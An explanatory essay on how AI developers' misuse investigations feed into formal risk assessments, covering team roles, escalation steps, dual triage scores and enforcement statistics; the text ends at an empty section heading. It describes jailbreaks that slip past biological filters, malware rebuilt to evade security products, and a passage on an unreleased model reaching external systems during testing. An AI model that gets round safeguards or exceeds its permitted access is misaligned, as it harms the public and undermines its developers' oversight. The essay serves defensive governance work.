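# Who at AI developers carries misuse findings into risk assessments

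## The teams, the documents and the steps between them

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build large AI models and sell access to them. Some of the people who buy or steal that access use it to break into computer networks, run frauds or seek help with weapons. The developers employ investigators to find and ban these users. A different team usually writes the risk assessments, which are formal judgements of how likely and how severe the harms from a model are, given its safeguards. A company relies on its risk assessment when it decides whether to release a model or keep selling it.

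A misuse finding is a documented conclusion about what a user did, or tried to do, with a model. When an investigator bans a dangerous user and records such a finding, who must then ask whether the company's risk assessment is still right?

Developers have published much more about how they reach the decision to ban a user than about where the finding goes next. Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence* lists six stages in its investigators' work: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. "Strengthen" means using the finding to improve policies, product safeguards and classifiers, which are automatic filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. None of the six stages is a check on the risk assessment. Anthropic's staff may well make that check, but readers can't tell from the page whose job it is.

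The timetable for the assessments leaves the same gap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also do an extra analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. A misuse finding about an existing model doesn't require an extra analysis, so one that arrives the week after a Risk Report can wait months for the next report without anyone breaking a rule.

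### Five groups

Five groups are involved in carrying misuse findings into risk assessments, though their names differ between companies and a small developer may combine several of them. Companies say more about what each group produces than about what they reward it for, so outsiders have to infer the incentives from job adverts and published work.

The threat intelligence team traces malicious users, their methods and their links to known groups. Anthropic advertised for a *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator* to detect, investigate and disrupt misuse, write intelligence reports and turn findings into systematic improvements. The team's most visible product is a series of public reports. The latest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from hacking and scams to biological misuse. In one of them,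 a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products could not detect it. A team with these duties probably gets credit for stopping operations and producing intelligence that governments and other companies can use.

The trust and safety team writes the usage rules, reviews flagged activity and acts against accounts. It keeps the enforcement record, a log of warnings, bans and referrals to police. At Anthropic this work falls to a larger Safeguards team, and an advert for a product manager there describes building detections, evaluations and interventions so that new models can reach users safely. The work is high-volume and must meet launch dates. Its natural measures of success are speed and accuracy across very many accounts, so staff have little reason to spend long on any one account.

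The frontier red team tests models for dangerous capabilities and tries to defeat the safeguards. Its members produce test results, and as researchers they gain most from showing something new. Their work sometimes overlaps with the investigators' work. Anthropic's red team analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, some of which the Threat Intelligence team had found. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk users from low-risk ones, but that orchestration does, meaning roughly how well a user gets AI to run the parts of an attack as one operation. Here outsiders can see findings pass from one team to another. Anthropic reports that the work led to updated classifiers and other detectors, which are again repairs to the safeguards.

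An officer or a committee runs the safety framework, the developer's published policy on severe risks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. These people need an assessment that will withstand criticism and be finished by the time the model is ready. Reopening a finished assessment takes up their time and may embarrass them.

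The board of directors comes last. It oversees the executives and in some cases must approve their decisions. Directors are responsible for the company as a whole, and they depend heavily on what the executives choose to show them.

Even if each of these groups does its job well, a misuse finding can lead to a ban and never reach the risk assessment.

### What a risk assessment claims

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic sets one at the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using weapons that could kill on a catastrophic scale. Its main safeguard is a set of classifiers that block the relevant questions and answers. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards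 in place. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put its contribution to catastrophic risk in this category at "very low but not negligible", but said it was highly uncertain whether its stronger models had reached the threshold.

That verdict rests on three different claims, and a misuse finding can upset any of them.

One claim is about what the model can do. Anthropic cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so it tests its models on substitute tasks. It concedes that good results on those tasks are hard to translate into an estimate of how much a model would help a real attacker over months of work. Because of the same difficulty, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use and misuse. On that view, if a user gets further with the model than the testers did, the user's result is better evidence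 than the test, and the estimate of capability should rise.

Another claim is about whether the safeguards hold. The main worry is a universal jailbreak, which gets past the filters on almost any question in the forbidden field. Anthropic had estimated that an effective, publicly known one would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it knew of none in more than six months, but the jailbreaks that hired testers and outside researchers had reported privately were taking longer to fix than it had hoped. A single banned user with a working jailbreak would count against that record. Anthropic had also described looking for such users by running slower, more thorough filters over past traffic, but has since given this less priority because the results were not "actionable enough".

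A finding about safeguards may involve no attacker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its next Risk Report that its biological classifiers had not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with the models. Roughly 50,000 people had that access. The gap did not change what the models could do, but it meant that one of the main safeguards the assessment relied on was missing for a large group of users for eleven months.

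The remaining claim is about who the attackers are and how they work. Anthropic expects a would-be weapon maker without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that keep working. It accepts that this assumption may be wrong, in which case it would have less confidence in its safeguards. Findings from real cases are about the only direct check on such assumptions. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a hacktivist, several profit-seeking individuals and a state spy who each kept up campaigns against many victims, work that a year earlier would have taken many skilled operators. A cyber risk assessment that still assumed only well-staffed groups could run such campaigns would be out of date, even if the model and its filters had not changed. The cases provide little evidence about biological risk, because a criminal would still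 have to succeed in the laboratory.

A misuse finding can affect a risk claim about a different subject. In one of the September cases, criminals used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator would file that under cybercrime, and somebody has to know both the September document and Anthropic's February assessment to connect it to biological weapons. One route to such a weapon that the assessment considers is the theft of a key from a customer whose account is exempt from the filters, and the September case gives a useful figure for how long a thief can go on using a key.

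### Seven steps from a ban to a revised assessment

The path from the investigator's desk to the risk assessment has seven steps.

1. Detect. A classifier, a complaint, a partner company or an investigator's own search turns up suspicious activity.
2. Investigate. Investigators establish what the user did, by what method and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. The ban usually falls here.
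3. Escalate. Someone passes the finding to a person with more authority, under a stated rule and time limit.
4. Translate into evidence. Someone who understands both the case and the assessment writes down which claim the finding affects, in which direction and how strongly.
5. Reopen the assessment. A person with the authority to do so goes back to the finished argument and checks whether it survives the new evidence.
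6. Decide. The company keeps its judgement, strengthens the safeguards, or restricts or withdraws the model.
7. Record and report. Someone writes down the disposition, meaning the outcome of the finding for the risk assessment, and informs the board and any authority with a right to know. "No change" is a valid disposition if the reason stands next to it.

Anthropic's account of its investigations covers detecting and investigating misuse, repairing safeguards and sharing intelligence. Under its scaling policy, experts draft the Risk Report, the chief executive and the responsible officer approve it, and the board receives it. Neither document assigns anyone to the steps in between, which are escalating the findings and translating them for the Risk Report.

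Translating misuse findings into risk assessments is difficult, partly because investigators and risk assessors use the word "uplift" differently. Both mean the extra harm that a person can do with AI, but Anthropic's investigators assess it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The weapons threshold concerns whether people with basic training can now do what once took an expert. A report that an operator hit more targets in less time does not show whether that is the case. Findings about cyberattacks have no obvious place in the assessments, because the thresholds in the current scaling policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, with no separate row for cyberattacks.

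OpenAI has come closer, on paper, to connecting misuse findings with risk assessments. It lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk analysis. When it accepts a model's risks, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so would no longer hold. For models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, it commits to updating its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that those reasons have been "materially undermined". This gives the fifth step a trigger, but someone still has to notice from a case file that one of the conditions has been met.

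For most misuse findings, a developer can repair the filter without reopening its risk assessment. A romance scam has no bearing on a judgement about catastrophic risk, and reconsidering the assessment after every ban would keep a company from finishing it. But a repair fixes only the flaw that someone found. If the assessment included an estimate of how often such flaws appear, that estimate also needs review, and the engineer who fixed the filter has no reason to review it.

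### Doing a step and answering for it

Several people may work on one step. For example, an investigator may describe a technique, a red-team researcher may reproduce it on the current model, and a lawyer may check whether the company has to notify anyone. Doing this work doesn't make any of them the accountable owner, the one named person who must answer for whether the step gets done and explain any delay.

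METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes a version of this distinction in its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). In the template, a board committee or similar body oversees the risk process. The heads of research or product own the risks their activities create and manage the response to serious incidents. A manager outside those activities, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and an audit function tells the board whether the arrangement works. Giving ownership to the head of product is debatable because that person can order a fix but also has the most to lose from a delayed launch. The separate monitor is meant to offset that incentive.

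Most public commitments are less specific. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers and finds accountability provisions in all of them, but it counts stated intentions to set up internal or external oversight. A policy can meet that standard without naming anyone who must pass misuse findings to the people who write the risk assessment.

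### Misuse and incidents that a model causes

Misuse is when a person uses a model to cause harm they intend, while a model-caused incident is when the model does something harmful that nobody asked for. The degree of automation does not determine which category an incident belongs to. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, but these were misuse because people had picked the targets.

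Incidents caused by models are relevant here only where they show how a company uses evidence from the field in a risk decision, as one at OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. During internal cyber testing, an unreleased model had reached external systems in an incident that also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident had added urgency to its work on safeguards, as had early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training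 by trial and reward, and began a new version of the framework. Two weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

Evidence from an actual event thus helped change a major decision within weeks. OpenAI did not have to identify a stranger or work out a user's intentions from chat logs, as it would with a misuse finding, because the model and the test were both its own. The company also had separate evidence about Astra's capability, so it is hard to say how much the incident alone would have influenced the decision.

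## Investigating misuse and deciding what to escalate

A misuse case can start inside or outside the company. Anthropic's investigators draw on automatic detection tools, the enforcement team that reviews accounts, intelligence partners and public sources. OpenAI lists more ways it can learn of what it calls AI safety incidents: automated monitoring, employees who raise a concern, users who write to support or fill in a form, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on or off its platform.

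These channels pick up different cases. A classifier can screen a huge number of conversations but detects only the kinds of request that engineers trained it to detect. An outside partner may recognise a user whose requests look harmless one at a time. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft's threat intelligence team described a method of stealing data and delivering malware that Anthropic also found in its case on the Russian espionage group. Anthropic was able to add how the group had used Claude models to run the operation.

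Once a case is open, investigators read the activity, work out what the user was trying to do and how, and look for other accounts that the same people control. OpenAI combines AI agents with human reviewers for this. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), they look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological misuse or illicit copying of the models, and can gather evidence across several accounts. This matters because someone who splits a project between accounts may look innocent in each one.

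Even a thorough investigator sees only part of most operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that an operator may use different AI models at different points. An investigator may therefore see a request to fix some code but never learn what the code did, which makes it hard to judge how much the model contributed to the harm.

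Anthropic says that in every case it published in September, it disrupted the activity, used what it had learned to strengthen safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The broadcaster WDBO reported that Anthropic also added stronger safeguards to its latest models to restrict biological research that could be used for weapons. But Anthropic chose the September cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and an ordinary case probably ends with just a ban and an entry in the enforcement record.

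### Why a ban usually closes the case

A ban is quick, managers can count it, and an investigator can probably get one without asking another department. It also removes the urgency. Any more time spent on the banned user is time taken from investigating users who still have access, so it makes sense for the investigator to move on.

Banning an account also stops the developer from observing it. Network defenders face a similar choice between removing an intruder at once and watching for longer to learn more. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) discuss this choice in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current incident guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some defenders redirect the intruder to a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can watch in relative safety. Nelson and colleagues warn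 that delaying removal can be dangerous and advise talking to lawyers first.

An AI developer has less room to wait, because a user who keeps access may keep getting help from the model. In dangerous cases, banning the user quickly is usually right. Risk assessors must then rely on records the company already holds.

Investigation records may not contain what a risk assessor needs in usable form. To justify a ban, an investigator only has to show that the user broke a rule. An assessor would also want to know how much progress the model helped the user make, which requests the filters blocked, how the user got around the filters, and how long the method worked before anyone noticed. The investigator has often seen much of this, but has little reason to write it down once the violation is clear.

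The developer may later delete the logs too. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to weigh the chance of a prosecution and the cost of storage when deciding how long to keep evidence. A developer that wanted to use its cases in risk assessments would also have to consider the date of the next assessment.

Some evidence appears only when someone compares cases. In its study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic summarised each account and analysed them together, and found that orchestration distinguished the high-risk users. The earliest bans were about a year old by the end of the study period, so a company that relies on occasional studies like this will learn some things late.

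### Two triage questions

Triage means deciding which cases need attention first, and from whom. For misuse cases it involves two separate questions:

- **The danger question:** is anyone in danger now?
- **The assessment question:** does the case contradict an assumption in the current risk assessment?

In one invented case, a man tells a chatbot that he will attack his former partner tonight and asks how long the police take to arrive. The company may have to contact the police because someone is in immediate danger. But the case doesn't change an assessment of catastrophic risk, because that assessment makes no assumption about whether violent men use chatbots.

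A student with no laboratory and no wish to hurt anyone might copy a jailbreak from a public forum, find that it gets past the biological filters on almost every question, play with it for an evening and stop. The student would endanger nobody, but the case would be directly relevant to estimates, such as Anthropic's, of how rarely a working jailbreak of that kind would be publicly available.

Both answers are yes if a trained biologist uses the same jailbreak for weeks to solve problems with a dangerous pathogen. If someone asks for a phishing email, the model refuses, and the company closes the account, both answers are no.

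A single severity scale would most likely measure harm. For instance, OpenAI's framework describes systemic risk partly in terms of incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The student's jailbreak would rank at the bottom of any such scale, and an investigator with a long queue would ban the account and move on to the next case. If the company instead gave a high score to everything that bears on the risk assessment, it would alert the night shift whenever an estimate in the assessment looked doubtful. The man's threat needs an answer within the hour from someone who can call the police, while the jailbreak needs one within days from someone who knows the assessment.

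Investigators can usually tell from the case file how dangerous a case is. Telling whether it contradicts the risk assessment is harder, because they have to know what the assessors assumed. For example, an investigator who ranked cases by the user's skill would put an amateur last, even if that amateur had broken into a dozen companies and the assessment had assumed amateurs couldn't.

Investigators won't reread a long Risk Report for each case. The assessors could write a one-page list of their main assumptions, with examples of what would contradict each, for investigators to keep at hand. Most of the list could come from the conditions that OpenAI already records when it accepts a model's risks, but OpenAI's framework doesn't mention giving investigators such a list.

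Some false alarms would still get through, especially at first, but they seem worth tolerating. Each one takes an assessor perhaps an hour, while after a mistaken "no" the case closes and nobody looks at it again.

### OpenAI's incident response plan

OpenAI handles incidents under an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it summarises in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The plan covers many types of incident, including those the company must report by law. A separate plan may cover some cybersecurity incidents.

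After someone detects a possible incident, staff follow the plan's procedures to decide whether it qualifies as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. Response teams then establish its root cause, scope and impact, and contain it if necessary. After the investigation, OpenAI works on longer-term solutions to the root causes. Staff also check whether the company has to report the incident to an authority or should tell anyone else. OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed", to record what it learned and finish any open tasks.

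The retrospective is the natural place to ask whether the incident contradicts the risk assessment. OpenAI has made it optional without explaining when one is needed. People will assume a case doesn't need one if it ended in a clean ban, with no victim and no press coverage.

The public summary contains no severity levels and no time limits for the company's internal steps. It also doesn't identify who sets the severity, who leads an investigation or who can order a retrospective. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists officers who may propose changes to it, including the Head of Preparedness. However, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), the company has since dissolved the Preparedness team and reassigned its duties.

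OpenAI does not give its definition of an AI safety incident, so it is also unclear how many misuse cases the plan applies to. If the definition excludes ordinary bans, even compulsory retrospectives would not cover them.

In its risk analysis, OpenAI does refer to incident investigations, and it gives a serious incident as one possible reason to update its EU report on a model. But the summary of its incident plan includes no step that requires investigators to send their conclusions to the people who do that analysis, so an assessor has to look for them or an investigator has to think of sending them.

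The full plan may well fill some of these gaps. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep parts of it private, because a user who knew the exact severity thresholds could try to stay below them. But that reason doesn't apply to the rest, since an attacker would gain nothing from learning which officer owns the process or whether staff check every closed investigation against the risk assessment.

#### What OpenAI added in the autumn

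On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published a newer account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which includes a part on incident response and disclosure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it where possible and appropriate. This is an improvement for the assessment question, because the student's jailbreak was a safeguard failure and would now call for an investigation even though it harmed nobody.

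Employees can also nominate incidents for public disclosure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that disagreements over disclosure go to the Safety Advisory Group. That group also advises on whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, so a disputed incident now reaches people who could connect it to the risk assessment. An incident may never reach them this way if everyone agrees about disclosure. Neither news report mentions severity levels, a required retrospective or a named owner.

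OpenAI has been more exact about incidents that its own models cause. In September it introduced a process for these incidents in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI sorts cases into three tracks. The company will publish a case within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. More complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. Employees can go to senior leadership if their colleagues overrule them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives early guidelines for arguing that a training run is safe, including a part on investigating misalignment incidents.

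The six- and twelve-day deadlines are for telling the public, so a company could meet them without changing its risk assessment. But they show that OpenAI can sort varied and uncertain cases into tracks and commit to a date for most of them. It could do the same for misuse findings, although it controls less of the evidence when the person responsible is outside the company.

### What carries over from computer security

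Computer security teams have handled incidents for decades, and they too have had trouble getting the lessons to the right people. The 2012 edition of the NIST guide described incident response as a cycle run by a separate team, which turned to improvements after the incident was over. That suited a time when incidents were rare and usually took a day or two to resolve. Nelson and colleagues replaced the cycle because incidents are now frequent and recovery can take months. They write that lessons should often be shared with others as soon as someone identifies them. A developer that bans a user, closes the case and perhaps holds a retrospective later still follows the 2012 model.

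Several of the guide's practices would suit misuse cases with little change. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider naming a lead for each incident, and they recommend tracking each case with a summary, the tasks assigned and the expected time for each. At an AI developer, the lead could stay responsible for the case after the ban, until someone has recorded its outcome.

The guide advises organisations to prioritise incidents by estimated severity and urgency rather than handle them in the order they arrive. The estimates should draw on factors such as how far the attacker has got and who the attacker seems to be. The guide has no standard severity levels, so each organisation has to write its own.

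Nelson and colleagues also distinguish escalation, which means adding resources or time, from elevation, which means involving higher management. Passing a misuse finding to someone with more authority is elevation in their terms. The distinction is useful because the student's jailbreak may need a decision from the officer who runs the safety framework without needing more investigators.

The guide is less helpful on risk assessment. It recommends that organisations consider past incidents when they adjust their risk strategy. It also says that a standard method of calculating risk makes it easier to compare the estimated impact of incidents with the actual impact, which comes close to addressing how incidents should inform risk assessments. But Nelson and colleagues rate both points as medium priority for incident response, below learning from the response itself, and they leave it to other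 guides to explain how to conduct risk assessments. A developer could follow the NIST guidance fully and still fail to bring a misuse finding to its risk assessors.

Other parts of NIST's guide fit AI misuse badly because they mainly address harm to the organisation itself. NIST's definition of an incident includes violations of acceptable use policies, which could cover a good deal of AI misuse, but its examples are mainly attacks on the systems and data of an organisation or its suppliers. Much of the guide is about restoring systems from clean backups and closing the attacker's way in. When someone misuses an AI model, the developer's systems may keep working normally, and the victims may be strangers who never learn that a model was involved. The developer then has nothing to restore and is under less pressure to find out what went wrong.

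Root causes also differ, since a break-in may result from a software flaw that engineers can patch, while misuse may result from the model being good at something dangerous. Engineers can block the wording that one user found, but the model keeps the ability, and another user may reach it with different wording.

### Corrections to the model as well as the user

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident response to the possibility that some catastrophic risks will appear only after a model's release. It divides the developer's work into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

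*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises the corrections a developer can make. The developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people may use the model, remove capabilities or features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper also calls for continuous logging and for thresholds for applying a correction.

A ban is among the narrowest of these measures and suits cases where the problem is one user. If a case shows that the model is more capable than the assessors believed, a ban still leaves every other user with access to that capability. An investigator who asks only whether to ban the account will not consider the wider measures, and probably lacks the authority to order them. Thresholds agreed in advance would help, because staff could point to a rule instead of arguing for an expensive restriction during an incident.

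O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that developers have reasons to avoid corrections, including harm to the company and coordination problems. A company that withdraws a popular feature may lose customers to a competitor that keeps a similar one. They also focus on the correction itself rather than the written assessment. A developer could promptly remove a dangerous feature but leave the mistaken estimate in its assessment, where it could be used in deciding about the next model.

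### A sample severity table

The levels and time limits in the table below are invented for illustration. Each case gets two independent scores, one for each triage question.

| Score | Is anyone in danger now? | Time limit | Does the case contradict the risk assessment? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Credible threat to life, or an attack under way on an essential service | Call the duty manager within 1 hour; decide on police contact within 4 hours | Strong evidence against a claim that supported the release decision | Tell the owner of the assessment within 1 working day; write a disposition within 5 |
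| 2 | Identifiable people or organisations are losing money or data | Stop the access and decide whether to warn victims within 24 hours | Evidence that makes an important estimate doubtful | Tell the owner within 3 working days; write a disposition within 15 |
| 1 | Harmful attempt with no identifiable victim | Decide on the account within 5 working days | Fits the assessment but adds useful detail | Include in a monthly review; write a disposition before the next assessment |
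| 0 | No sign of danger | Close this part of the case | No bearing on the assessment | Record "no change" with a one-line reason |

The man who threatens his former partner scores 3 for danger and 0 for relevance to the risk assessment, while the student with the jailbreak scores 0 for danger and 3 for relevance. Because the two scores are separate, an assessor hears about the student's case the next working day. With a single harm score, the case would have ended with the ban.

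The time limits start when an investigator has grounds for the score, which may be well before the ban. If the law sets a shorter deadline, that deadline applies. If the investigator can't tell whether a case contradicts the assessment, the higher score applies until an assessor lowers it. Either score can change as new facts arrive.

The incident lead closes a case only when both halves of it have an outcome, such as a ban and a written disposition. In the monthly review, someone has to read the minor cases together, because twenty users who each got slightly further than expected may be stronger evidence than one dramatic case. A company could test its escalation thresholds by applying them to last year's cases and counting how many would have reached an assessor and how many of those should have.

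## Turning enforcement records into evidence about capability thresholds

A risk assessor can learn from an enforcement record which accounts the company acted against and under which rule, but a capability threshold concerns what the model enables people to do. To find evidence of that, the assessor has to go back to individual cases, because the totals that developers publish contain almost no information about the model's abilities.

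### What developers count

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as it reported for the previous six months. Earlier totals appear in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
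| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

It would be easy to read the last row as a sign that Claude had become much more dangerous. But the number of bans is roughly the product of four quantities, plus errors:

bans = accounts × share that break a rule × share of those the company detects × share of those it bans + mistaken bans

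This formula doesn't include the model's abilities. They may affect the result indirectly, since a more useful model probably attracts more criminals, but a company that doubled its customers and changed nothing else would also ban about twice as many accounts. Anthropic doesn't publish its number of accounts alongside its number of bans, so an outsider can't correct for growth.

Policy may have changed too. In August 2025, Anthropic described its enforcement actions as a response to violations of its Usage Policy. By January 2026, the description also covered its consumer and commercial terms and its Supported Region Policy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude in China, where the company doesn't sell it, to laboratories that want to copy the model's abilities. One such network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts,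 and these networks replace each account that Anthropic bans. A single reseller can therefore add tens of thousands of bans to the total even if nobody used the accounts to attack a computer or ask about a weapon.

Detection methods also affect the total. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, user reports and hash-matching, which compares uploaded files with known illegal ones. A company that improves any of these will find more violations even if its users behave as before. Developers could help readers allow for this by breaking down their figures by detection method, as Anthropic does for child safety. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, it attributes 12,614 to hash-matching and 2,018 to a classifier that recognises previously unknown material. It gives no such breakdown for bans.

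Some bans are mistakes. In the second half of 2025 Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. In the first half of 2026 it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11%. People who appeal aren't typical of everyone the company bans, so these rates don't apply to all bans, but the increase suggests that the larger ban total includes more accounts that had done nothing wrong.

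A company can also respond to misuse without banning the account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes other options, such as extra monitoring, stricter blocking and loss of access to advanced cyber or biological capabilities. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in fields where defenders and attackers make similar requests. If a company started restricting accounts it would once have banned, its ban count would fall even if misuse stayed the same.

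OpenAI publishes no comparable total. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives government requests for user data and reports of child exploitation for the first half of 2026, but no number of banned accounts. Its filing under the European Union's Digital Services Act is more detailed, with breakdowns by type of violation, detection method and restriction, but it covers only activity in the EU. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns that the data may not be comparable between periods. One piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and OpenAI files warnings under suspensions, so the total for "suspensions" includes people who never lost access.

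These headline figures don't show which model an account used, how skilled its operators were, how far they got, or whether the model gave them anything they lacked. An assessor needs all four facts to compare a case with a capability threshold.

### Why a risk score is not enough

Anthropic has produced a more informative analysis of a small part of its caseload. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse and shows the importance of orchestration. It covers only cyber cases with enough detail for the researchers to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For comparison, Anthropic banned more than 2.1 million accounts in 2025.

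Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the threat from the user, including intent, technical skill and attempts to avoid detection. Another 35 reflect the model's capacity to enable the harm and the riskiness of the product through which the user reached it. The last 30 reflect actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add the parts because multiplying them would give a zero to any case with one part missing. Their example is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The user has no harmful intent, but the company still needs to know about the exploit.

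The score helps decide which cases deserve attention, but assessing a capability threshold requires judging how much the model added to what the attacker could have done without it. The published method has no separate estimate of what the attacker could have done without Claude, and it gives skilled attackers extra points even though their skill is a reason to suspect that the model contributed less. Two cases could both score 60, one because an expert used the model to do familiar work faster and the other because a beginner used it to do an expert's job, but only the beginner's case would provide much evidence about a threshold.

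Like ban counts, the score can rise over time because detection improves. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Counting an attacker's techniques doesn't solve the problem either. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. An espionage group that scored the maximum of 100 used it for 30, but so did many medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used it for more. The kind of help an actor asked for was more revealing. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network) averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The most important fact about the espionage case was the group's orchestration, but ATT&CK has no entry for it, so an investigator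 who recorded only ATT&CK techniques would leave it out.

### A form with seven fields

A translated finding could fit on one page. The form below begins with the model's name and version, followed by seven other fields. Anyone who can't fill in a field should write "unknown", because a guess may look like a fact by the time it reaches the assessment.

| Field | What to write | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
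| Prior skill | What the operators could do before the model helped | Threat intelligence investigator |
| Step | The exact part of the operation that the model helped with | Threat intelligence investigator |
| Without the model | What the operators could have achieved otherwise, and with which tools | Investigator drafts; frontier red team tests |
| Model's own work | What the model did without human direction | Investigator drafts from the logs; red team tests |
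| Failed safeguard | Which protection failed, and how | Trust and safety team; red team retests the method |
| Confidence | One rating for what happened and another for what it implies | Investigator for the events; red team for the implication |
| Affected sentence | The exact words in the risk assessment, and whether the case weakens or supports them | The person responsible for the assessment |

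The best evidence of operators' prior skill comes from before the model helped, such as their earlier attacks, their opening questions and the errors they couldn't fix. Guru and colleagues had Claude grade users' technical skill from their prompts and tool use. That is practical for hundreds of accounts, but in an important case an investigator should check the grade by hand, because model-written code can make a beginner look like an expert.

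The investigator has to describe the step the model carried out in enough detail for a tester to repeat it. "Helped with hacking" is too vague, while "wrote a working exploit for a flaw in a file-transfer server, given only the server's software" is specific enough. If it mattered most that the model linked several steps together, the investigator should describe the whole sequence.

**Without the model.** This field is usually the hardest to fill in, and the answer depends on the comparison. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides which categories of risk to track partly by asking whether someone could already cause the outcome without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. A criminal in 2026 could switch to a competitor's model or download one. That alternative is irrelevant under the 2021 baseline, but if the baseline is today's tools, it may mean that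 this particular model added very little. The form should name the baseline, because an investigator who writes "they could have used another chatbot" may be right about the criminals without answering the threshold question.

The logs may show whether the model or the operator chose the target, decided what to try next and corrected the mistakes. If the operator supplied a clever idea at the critical moment, the model deserves only part of the credit for the success.

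**Failed safeguard.** More than one safeguard may have failed, including the model's own refusal, a filter on its answers and the monitoring of the account. Or none may have applied because the request looked like legitimate security work. This field has to stay separate from the capability fields. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds in terms of serious harm that an AI system could enable without additional safeguards. If a filter blocked the request, the case shows that the filter worked, but not whether the model could have done the task.

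A single confidence rating would hide cases where an investigator is certain that the model wrote an exploit but doesn't know whether it worked on the victim's network.

In the "affected sentence" field, the assessor copies out the sentence of the risk assessment that the case affects, so they can't dismiss the case as "useful context". If the case affects no sentence, the assessor writes "none" and gives a reason. The completed form then goes to whoever has the power to reopen the assessment.

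### What the red team has to reproduce

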